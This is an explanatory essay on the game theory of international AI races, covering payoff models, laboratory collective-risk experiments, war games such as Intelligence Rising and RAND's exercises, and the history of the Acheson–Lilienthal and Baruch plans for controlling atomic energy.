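Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A modeler assigns each outcome a payoff, a number for how much a state values it, and then works out how the state would act to maximize its payoff. Nobody can measure these payoffs for superintelligence, but changing them shows which facts about AI would help or hinder a voluntary agreement.

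### One decision, two different games

The two states in the earlier example are each deciding whether to test their new AI models or race ahead and release them. Each gets a payoff of R if both test and P if both race. If only one races, the racer gets T and the tester gets S.

Suppose two rival states can each test or race. Each gets R = 3 if both test and P = 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets T and the other gets S = 0. When T = 5, this is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a collective action problem. A state gets 5 instead of 3 by racing if its rival tests, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race, and each gets 1 instead of 3. Trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will test still gains by racing.

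If T falls to 2 and nothing else changes, the states are in an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. The best reply to a rival that tests is now to test, so both testing and both racing are equilibria, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone. Each state will therefore test if it is confident enough that the other will. A state that puts the chance of its rival testing at *p* can expect 3*p* from testing and *p* + 1 from racing, so it should test if *p* is more than a half. If being left behind were worth −10 instead of 0, *p* would have to be more than about 92%.

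Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma in which each cuts safety to the minimum. This result follows from the assumption that states care more about their relative capability than about safety, because a rival could dominate them soon while the danger from badly controlled AI is further off. The model would therefore not describe a government that feared the AI more than its rival.

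### How quickly cheating must come to light

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, states can cooperate if they play the game repeatedly. Suppose each state follows a strategy called a grim trigger, complying with an agreement until it detects a violation and then racing forever. Each state values a payoff one period from now at *d* times the same payoff today, where *d* is less than 1. A state that cheats gets T in each of the *k* periods before its rival finds out, and P in every period after that.

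A state that always complies gets R + *d*R + *d*²R and so on, which adds up to R ÷ (1 − *d*). A cheat's payoffs add up to [T(1 − *d*ᵏ) + P*d*ᵏ] ÷ (1 − *d*). Compliance is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − *d*ᵏ) + P*d*ᵏ, or

*d*ᵏ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

The left side is the weight a state gives to everything that happens after it is caught cheating. The right side compares what the state gains by cheating with what it loses once cheating no longer benefits it.

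With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 0.5. If *d* = 0.9, compliance holds when detection takes six periods, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53, but not when it takes seven, since 0.9⁷ is 0.48. If the technology offers a decisive prize, so that T = 50, the right side rises to 0.96 and compliance fails even if the rival detects cheating after one period. With *d* still at 0.9, the largest T at which compliance holds is about 5.3 when detection takes six periods, 8.4 when it takes three, and 21 when it takes one.

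So faster detection helps a lot, but for any given delay, a large enough prize makes cheating worthwhile. The formula also understates the risk of cheating with winner-take-all technology, because it assumes that a cheat goes back to getting P once its rival finds out. If the cheat's lead is already decisive by then, the rival can't punish it. However patient the two states are, the threat of punishment can deter cheating only if detection comes before that point.

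The grim trigger is also crude, because one false alarm would end cooperation forever. A state that carries out the threat hurts itself too, since it gets P when it could have forgiven the cheating and returned to R. A rival that expects to be forgiven has less reason to fear the consequences of cheating.

### Racing to the Precipice

A state can take partial precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice with *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

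A success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − *e* to each of the others, while a disaster is worth 0 to every team. The enmity, *e*, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by taking risks.

Two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, each have an even chance of winning. If one lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε ÷ µ. Beating the rival is worth *e* if the AI works, which has probability *s*, so the expected gain is ε*se* ÷ µ. But if the team would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing, an expected loss of ε ÷ 2. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = µ ÷ 2*e*. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams choose *s* = 0.5, and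 half of all races end in disaster. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time.

With *n* teams the formula becomes *s* = µ ÷ *en*. Five teams would choose a safety level of only 0.2, because a team with one chance in five of winning has less to lose by being reckless. Lower enmity raises the safety level, and if two teams halve theirs to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

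Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
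| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so do two teams that learn they are almost equally capable. The last two rows show that knowing only one's own capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing everyone's, depending on the case. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they can slightly reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

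This is consistent with the repeated game, in which states benefit from learning whether a rival has broken an agreement. Here they have no agreement, and what they learn is how strong the rival is. Real inspectors could hardly find out whether a state had broken an agreement without also learning something about its strength.

### Luck, laggards and openness

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its decisiveness parameter, *m*, sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when *m* = 1 and 99% of the time when *m* = 50. More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a state gives up safety only if doing so is likely to win the race. In the plotted example, which has two very hostile states,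 knowing each other's capability makes the race safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate their model with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, and found in 1961 that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The model can explain this reaction, because in the model a state that thinks it is weak takes more risks, but many other theories could explain it too. The cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they do not test it.

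A state that is behind in a race can be more dangerous than the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, two states learn about a risky technology over time and decide when to use it. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly strong, the laggard cuts corners on safety, and the risk to both states falls if it catches up. Making a technology safer can also backfire, because states may then use versions they had considered too dangerous.

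*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain for such cases, named after the UN-linked agency that inspects civilian nuclear plants and helps countries build them. The lagging state gives up one kind of technology, and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing, but when technological leadership is very valuable, it prevents a race only if the gap between the states is neither too small nor too large.

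### When danger is enough to slow a race

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model a race between two firms that can respond to each other during the race, and they think their results may also apply to the United States and China. In their paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm is ahead of the safety research. A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a rate β with its rival's.

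The result depends on how the danger of racing, expressed as a single "effective hazard", compares with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, firms that start level with safety research won't keep to its pace. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping to that pace are both equilibria, as in an assurance game. Above 1, keeping to that pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not, since a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. In one example, the hazard is 0.9 and a slightly leading firm faces a rival that always races. The leader would earn 1.5% less by slowing down until the rival caught up than by racing, so it races, although both firms would be better off keeping to the pace of safety research.

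Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its progress until it releases a model. In the middle range, restraint now lasts only if the delay is short enough. Below the lower cutoff it fails whatever the delay, and above the upper cutoff it lasts whatever the delay. So if the danger is great enough, rivals may hold back without any threat of punishment. Faster safety research also helps: raising *g* to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that waits for the research gives up less growth. Safer technology can backfire in the other model because it makes a reckless choice less dangerous, but here better safety research shortens the wait.

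Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can't start again once they stop, and each would like the other to stop first. If a firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, and trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so both wait. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

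*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives rough estimates for a race among three laboratories. In its model, the laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates the work of machine learning engineers to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. If all three followed the same rule on the share of computing power that goes into research, this would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. One laboratory slowing down alone would achieve much less.

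The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race as hard as he had assumed, so the 4% is not a forecast. His finding that most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize is more useful, though it depends on the inputs and on the order in which he removes the causes. He also finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it. He acknowledges that this would also give the discoveries to foreign rivals.

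### Agreements among many states

If a treaty needs more than two members, some states will be tempted to let the others do the work. In a 1994 study of environmental treaties, the economist Scott Barrett showed that self-enforcing agreements can attract many members only when cooperation adds little to what states would do anyway.

A simplified version of his argument shows why. Suppose there are 20 states, and that a state loses 11 by taking precautions but gives every state, itself included, a benefit of *b*. If *b* = 4, no state takes precautions alone, but three can gain by acting together, since each receives 12 and loses 11. If one of the three left, the other two would receive only 8 each and would stop taking precautions, so nobody leaves. A fourth member could leave without ending the agreement, and would avoid losing 11 while giving up only 4, so the treaty stays at three. Each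 member then has a net gain of 1, compared with 69 if all 20 took part.

If *b* = 0.8, precautions are worth taking only once the treaty has at least 14 members, so by the same reasoning a treaty of 14 forms. This treaty is larger, but the states have less to gain from cooperating, since even full cooperation would bring each of them a gain of only 5.

States can avoid this by asking less of one another. A treaty that requires only easy precautions can attract nearly every state and still change very little. Barrett's work suggests that states have to choose between a demanding treaty with few members and a weak one with many, unless members can penalize states that stay out, for example by restricting trade.

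Free-riding is less of a problem at the frontier of AI. Two states that would both gain from joint precautions can't leave the work to anyone else, and the agreement would collapse if either withdrew. The problem returns if companies can move their laboratories to a third country or if many states learn to build dangerous systems.

Barrett later found that if states know exactly where a catastrophe begins and would lose enough by crossing that threshold, they face an assurance game, and a treaty only has to coordinate states that already want to stop. If they are unsure where the threshold is, each is tempted to go a little further, and they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold for AI is uncertain, since nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it.

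### Promises that a stronger state would not keep

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which no bargain lasts because one side would later have both the power and a reason to break it.

In a simple example, states A and B are in dispute over something worth 100 a year for ten years. If they went to war now, each would have an even chance of winning all of it and would lose 20 in the fighting, so each could expect 480. A peaceful split would give each 500. But in a year B will have an AI system that raises its chance of victory to 90%. After that, A could expect only 70 from a war over the remaining 900, so B would have no reason to offer it more. Even if B handed over the full 100 in the first year, A would get at most 170 in total, which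 is less than the 480 it can expect from war now, so A attacks.

B would promise to keep splitting equally, but A has no reason to believe it. Inspectors can't solve this, because B isn't hiding anything. The states would have to stop or slow the shift in power, for instance by sharing the technology as B develops it. Otherwise A may try to destroy B's project by sabotage or war.

Nuclear weapons make war less worthwhile, but they don't make the outcome fair. If war would cost A 450 instead of 20, attacking is worth only 50, so A does better to keep the peace and take 100 in the first year and nothing afterwards, even though it loses nearly everything in dispute.

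### Are the reasons for racing also reasons to cooperate?

A government usually races because it thinks that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that this belief is also a reason not to race. If the advantage is decisive, a rival that is about to lose may attack first, as A does in the example. A government in a hurry is also more likely to lose control of such a powerful system. If the government keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or assurance game, and that rational states should prefer mutual restraint.

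Katzke and Futerman's point about war is hard to dismiss because it needs only the premise that the racers already accept. Their point about losing control needs a further premise, since a government can believe both that superintelligence would win any war and that its own engineers could control it. T may then still be greater than R. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) observes that AI developers have justified speeding up by claiming to be better at safety than their competitors. Elon Musk, for example, presented his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Even if Katzke and Futerman are right that the race is an assurance game, such a game still has an equilibrium in which everyone races.

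*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two rival states would race and when they would pause. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, and one that pauses accepts none. If the cost of losing control is low relative to the value of winning, two evenly matched states are forced to race. As that cost rises, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and eventually each would pause whatever the other did. If the states are unevenly matched, there may be a stage at which the leader wants to pause but the laggard races to overtake it.

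Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are moving towards a pause, because open letters and opinion polls show growing concern about AI. But their model depends on how governments see the danger, and public concern is at best indirect evidence of that. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.

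### Who is playing, and for what

All of these models treat each player as a single decision-maker. But a government is run by people who may soon be out of office and may not care much about payoffs after they leave. If a leader has an 80% chance of surviving each period and cares only about payoffs while in power, the effective *d* in the repeated game falls from 0.9 to 0.72. With T = 5, compliance is then worthwhile only for delays of up to two periods, instead of six. A government may also comply while one of its companies cheats.

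Payoffs are no easier to estimate, especially when the winner may not control what it has built. Suppose that in the repeated game success is worth 50 to a cheat and disaster is worth −100. If the risk of disaster is 10%, T averages 35, which is too high for compliance to last even if cheating is detected after one period. If the risk is above about 19%, T falls below 21 and the agreement can hold. Above about 31%, T is less than R, and a state that expects its rival to comply has no incentive to cheat.

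These thresholds depend on the invented payoffs and hold P fixed, even though a race between two careless states would also be dangerous. But experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ by more than the gap between 10% and 31%. So two governments with the same interests and technology could be playing different games, and neither might know which game the other thinks it is playing. Researchers can remove that uncertainty in laboratory experiments by setting the payoffs and telling every participant what they are.

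## Laboratory experiments and war games on cooperation

In a laboratory, researchers can put people in roughly the position of rival states facing a common danger and pay them according to their choices. Because the researchers set the payoffs, they can change one thing at a time and see its effect. But the players are mostly students, who can lose a few dozen euros at worst. War games often have better-informed players and much more realistic scenarios, but nobody controls what the players think they are playing for.

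### Averting a shared loss

The standard experiment comes from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). The researchers divided 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into their group's fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone in the group kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they risked losing all the money they had left. The risk was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the other ten.

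Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, and the other five narrowly missed it. One group reached it when the risk was 50%, and none did when it was 10%.

Only the 90% version of the game really tests whether people can cooperate. A fair share of the target was €20 each, which left a student with €20. If nobody paid anything, a student could expect to keep €36 when the risk was 10%, €20 when it was 50% and €4 when it was 90%. So the groups facing a 10% risk had no good reason to reach the target, and those facing 50% had nothing to gain on average. At 90%, success would have left each member with five times as much as doing nothing, yet half the groups failed. Two governments that disagreed this much about the danger from AI would again have different incentives to cooperate.

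Other researchers have since repeated the 90% version under different conditions. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave the members of some groups unequal amounts, from €20 to €60, and found that the poorer members contributed a larger share of their money. A group can therefore reach its target in a way that some members could reasonably resent. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* let players tell one another how they felt and how they thought the game was going. This improved the results by keeping cooperative players from giving up when the fund fell behind, but it did not change how the free riders behaved.

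### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The students in those games knew exactly how much money their group had to contribute to avoid a loss. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) removed this certainty. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, plus €20 set aside so that nobody could lose their own money. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid five cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15.

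Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, though neither was binding. In some groups the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In others they knew only that it lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had bought their chips. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the students knew the size of the loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20. Each of the four versions had ten groups, with these average results:

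| Threshold | Loss | Chips proposed | Chips pledged | Chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Known | Uncertain | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Uncertain | Known | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold that would trigger it severely undermined cooperation. Students who faced an uncertain threshold pledged slightly more than the others, then bought about half of what they had pledged.

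Uncertainty about the threshold turns the game from an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, as Barrett's theory of treaties predicts. If a group is one chip short of a known threshold, the missing chip costs a student €1 and saves that student €15, so somebody will buy it. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets the five-cent return, so the buyer spends €1 to gain 20 cents. The group gains €2, but €1.80 of it goes to the other nine students.

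The students behaved somewhat better than the theory predicted, which was that they would buy nothing. More than a third of those facing an uncertain threshold bought exactly their ten cheap chips, which was public-spirited but not nearly enough. Success was fragile even when the threshold was known, and both failures there happened because a single student out of ten bought far fewer chips than pledged.

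With these payoffs, a student has a selfish reason to buy the last expensive chip if the range of possible thresholds is less than about 16 chips wide, because each chip then lowers the risk by more than six percentage points. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested groups with uncertainty above and below such a dividing line. As they predicted, collective action succeeded when uncertainty was small and failed when it was large.

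This is discouraging for an agreement on AI, since nobody knows where AI's danger point lies, or whether it has one. A state that stops one step earlier bears the whole burden of stopping but gets only part of the benefit, a slightly lower risk for everyone. Having fewer players would help. If the agreement mainly concerns the United States and China, each gets something like half the benefit of its own restraint, whereas each student got a tenth. Governments might also learn more about the danger over time, while the students had to buy all their chips at once. But states might gain by getting ahead of one another, which the students could not, and this would make restraint harder.

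Governments could agree on their own limit, such as one on training computation, but crossing it would not immediately cause a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg think this is why climate negotiators wanted science to set their threshold, since a political one would not have been credible. An agreed limit needs a separate penalty, and they suggest restricting trade with countries that stay out.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews earlier experiments and concludes that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. So it may be worth convincing governments that AI has a danger point even if nobody can tell them where it is, although that may not be enough.

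### Punishment without a ruler

People may be able to make one another cooperate when the danger itself does not. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, had 240 students play an investment game in groups of four. Each student received 20 units of money per round and could put any of them into a common project. Each unit invested paid 0.4 units to every member, including the investor, so the investor lost 0.6 units while the group as a whole gained 0.6. In half of the rounds, the students could see what the others had invested and then pay one unit to take three away from another member.

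Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups so that no two students ever met again. Punishing a free rider therefore could not benefit the punisher later, but more than four in five students did it at least once. In the last round with punishment, about three quarters of the students invested at least 15 of their 20 units, while in the last round without it, about three quarters invested five or fewer. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishments mainly to anger at people who did not contribute.

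Those students had no say in whether their game included punishment, whereas sovereign states have to agree to it. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach put 84 people in groups of 12 and let them choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a community that allowed fines and rewards and one that did not. Only 37% chose the community with sanctions at first, and they earned less than the others. By the final round 93% were in it, and they were contributing 19 of their 20 units to the common pool, compared with three in the other community.

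Because the original experiment had only seven groups in one laboratory, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European cities. They set three tests in advance: most people had to end up in the community with sanctions, and its members had to contribute more and earn more than outsiders. The results passed all three tests in five cities. In Oxford and Warsaw, members did not earn significantly more than outsiders, and in Oxford only 64% chose sanctions in the final round. In Valencia, where the results passed, members contributed only about 11 units.

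In all seven cities, members earned less than outsiders in the early rounds, when they were still spending money to fine one another. Someone who judged the system by those rounds would have left, and a government facing an election might do the same.

These experiments show that people can keep an agreement without a ruler, but the experimental setup did some of what a ruler would do. The computer reported everyone's contributions accurately, enforced every fine and prevented players from stealing from each other. Hiding the players' identities from one round to the next also made it hard to take revenge. When Nikos Nikiforakis let players punish their punishers in a 2008 experiment, players became more reluctant to punish, and contributions fell. States have more reason to be reluctant to punish a nuclear power, because the retaliation could be far worse.

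People who refused to join also could not benefit from the members' project or damage it, because each community shared out only what its own members had contributed. But a state that stays out of an AI agreement benefits from the members' caution and can still cause the accident they are trying to prevent. For the analogy to hold, the members would need something valuable to keep to themselves, such as access to chips.

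### Students and governments

The usual objection to these experiments is that students playing for the price of a dinner are poor stand-ins for governments, which have advisers, rivals, voters and much more to lose. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that they never told their students the game was about the climate. They argue that the results apply to any problem with the same structure, from space debris to overfishing.

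I find this reply more persuasive for the failures than for the successes.

Ten students who had no quarrel with one another, knew the odds and had seen everyone's pledges still failed to avoid a disaster, so hostile states may well fail too. States can negotiate at length, though, while the students could only exchange numbers. When students do succeed, it may be because they have advantages that states lack, such as having no quarrel with one another.

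A little evidence suggests that experienced negotiators bargain differently from students. In 2014 Brad LeVeck and colleagues had 102 people who worked in diplomacy, policy or business strategy play a simple game about dividing money. These professionals rejected low offers more often than students did, even though rejecting an offer left both sides with nothing. That doesn't suggest that professionals would reach a bargain over AI more easily. Lo Iacono and colleagues add that their own results may not hold outside Europe, or where punishing others costs more.

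### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is the longest published record of war games on advanced AI. Three of the researchers ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually 8 to 12 people took part, in teams representing the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn a team chose two policies and divided up its research effort, openly or in secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, often by rolling dice. The teams were working towards "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

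The players knew the arguments for caution. They came from AI companies, think tanks, universities and insurance firms, among others, and in at least ten games most of them worked in AI development or governance. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk.

In most games the teams raced to develop the technology, and in only a few did they agree to slow down or develop it jointly. When they did agree, the facilitator could ask each party in private whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with strong research capacity cheated. In quite a few games the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, much as state A attacks state B in the commitment problem, and a few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons.

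In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team about to deploy its most advanced system the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team accepted.

Players cooperated more, and games went better, when governments recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns, and paused development before reaching the most advanced systems. Deals drafted in a hurry at the end usually fell apart. A promise that the losing side would keep its independence made an attack less likely. American elections made cooperation harder, because a new president from the other party often abandoned the last one's agreements.

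It is hard to know how much of this the designers built into the game. They wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted first. The facilitator also made cheating easier or harder depending on how much work the players had put into verification, so the lesson that verification helps was partly a rule of the game. The games also averaged less than five hours, and a team that waited at the end would often have had no later turn in which to benefit. In terms of the repeated game, *d* had fallen to zero, and cheating or rushing is the predicted result.

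The record is also thin, because the facilitators relied on their memories and on reports they had filled in for only 17 of the 43 games. They do not say how many games ended well or badly. They found that the Chinese government team was usually steadier and more careful about safety than the American one, but most of the players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans. Their play reflects how such people imagine the Chinese government, which may have little to do with how it behaves.

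Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede most of these points. They designed the game mainly for teaching, and they say it is valuable because it makes players see how other parties' plans can wreck their own. In 2019, to unsettle players, they made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality. The game's pace turned out to be closer to actual progress than their own forecasts were.

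### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND, an American research institute with a long history of war gaming for the military, runs shorter exercises for policymakers. In the format described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players face an acute crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders among the players. His total of more than 1,400 player hours implies about 13 people per two-hour run. RAND now reports hundreds of simulations on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page.

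These exercises test something different from what Intelligence Rising tests. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs in which the players formed a mock committee of the National Security Council and recommended what the American government should do. Such a committee can recommend proposing an agreement to China, but the exercise can't show whether China would accept or keep it. The exercise is better evidence of what American advisers would think of first.

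One war-game scenario involved a biological crisis made possible by AI. According to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), the exercises suggested that nobody could realistically contain the AI capabilities involved, and the players gave priority to medical countermeasures and detecting threats. The report itself, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also proposes closer monitoring of how such capabilities spread. If the players were right about containment, an agreement to hold back the technology would come too late in that kind of crisis, but states could still cooperate on vaccines and disease surveillance.

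In spring 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a similar full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to prepare immediately for the most difficult scenarios but calls its findings preliminary.

RAND repeated a scenario four times, which is better than running it once because it shows whether a result depends on who took part, but not what caused the result. To find the cause, facilitators would have to run the same scenario many times and vary one feature, for example by giving the teams reliable inspectors in a randomly chosen half of the games. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising included no such comparison, so we have only the facilitators' judgement of how inspection affects the way experts play.

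## How earlier dangerous technologies were controlled

In the twentieth century, governments tried to control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as the gases that damage the ozone layer. The results ranged from near-complete success to a treaty that one of its founders secretly broke for almost 20 years. The cases can be compared by what each agreement restricted, who stood to gain by cheating, how others would find out, what happened to cheats, and how the agreement turned out.

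### A plan to own the atom

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its State Department wanted a plan for international control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the department's second-in-command, chaired the committee responsible for the plan, and David Lilienthal led the five consultants who did most of the work. One of them was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their plan, published in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

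The consultants thought inspection alone would not work. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector who finds one has learned little about its owner's intentions. They proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should run such plants instead of states. It would also own the world's uranium mines and carry out every other activity with a military use, while states could still run power stations under its licence. Inspectors would no longer have to guess at motives, because any dangerous plant the Authority did not run would be a violation.

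The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this was meant to leave a balance between countries if the scheme collapsed. A state that seized the plants on its own soil could expect its rivals to do the same, so it would not keep a long lead. The consultants also relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it unusable in a bomb, but this turned out to be impossible.

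The plan did not mention punishment. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history of the bomb, the consultants left it out deliberately, to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress liked, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and made his own changes. He presented the revised proposal on 14 June 1946 to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly had set up that January to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful.

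Baruch kept the international authority but added punishment. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he asked for penalties that were fixed in advance and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. They would cover offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He worried that a country that seized a plant might need only 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret, while one starting from nothing might need several years. Arms control specialists now call it breakout when a state leaves or violates an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond.

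The veto became the main subject of the argument, although Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both pointed out that it hardly mattered. The only serious sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and the other countries could go to war whether or not that power cast a veto.

The order of the steps mattered more. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole system was working, but one of the first steps was a survey of the world's uranium, including Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Under the plan, it would have to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could have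 learned what it wanted and then left. But the Americans reasonably feared sharing technical knowledge, which they could not take back.

### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. A committee under the Security Council would oversee compliance, with the veto intact, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. Since only the United States had any bombs, it alone would have had to give something up at once, and it would then have had to rely on Stalin's government to punish Soviet violations.

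Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the next six months as a debate in name only, in which neither side changed its position. Soviet cables in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that the Soviet position did shift slightly. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country seemed to oppose the idea of verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. The concession gave up little, though, because these bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

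In December ten members of the Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. This effectively ended the plan, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

### Was agreement ever possible?

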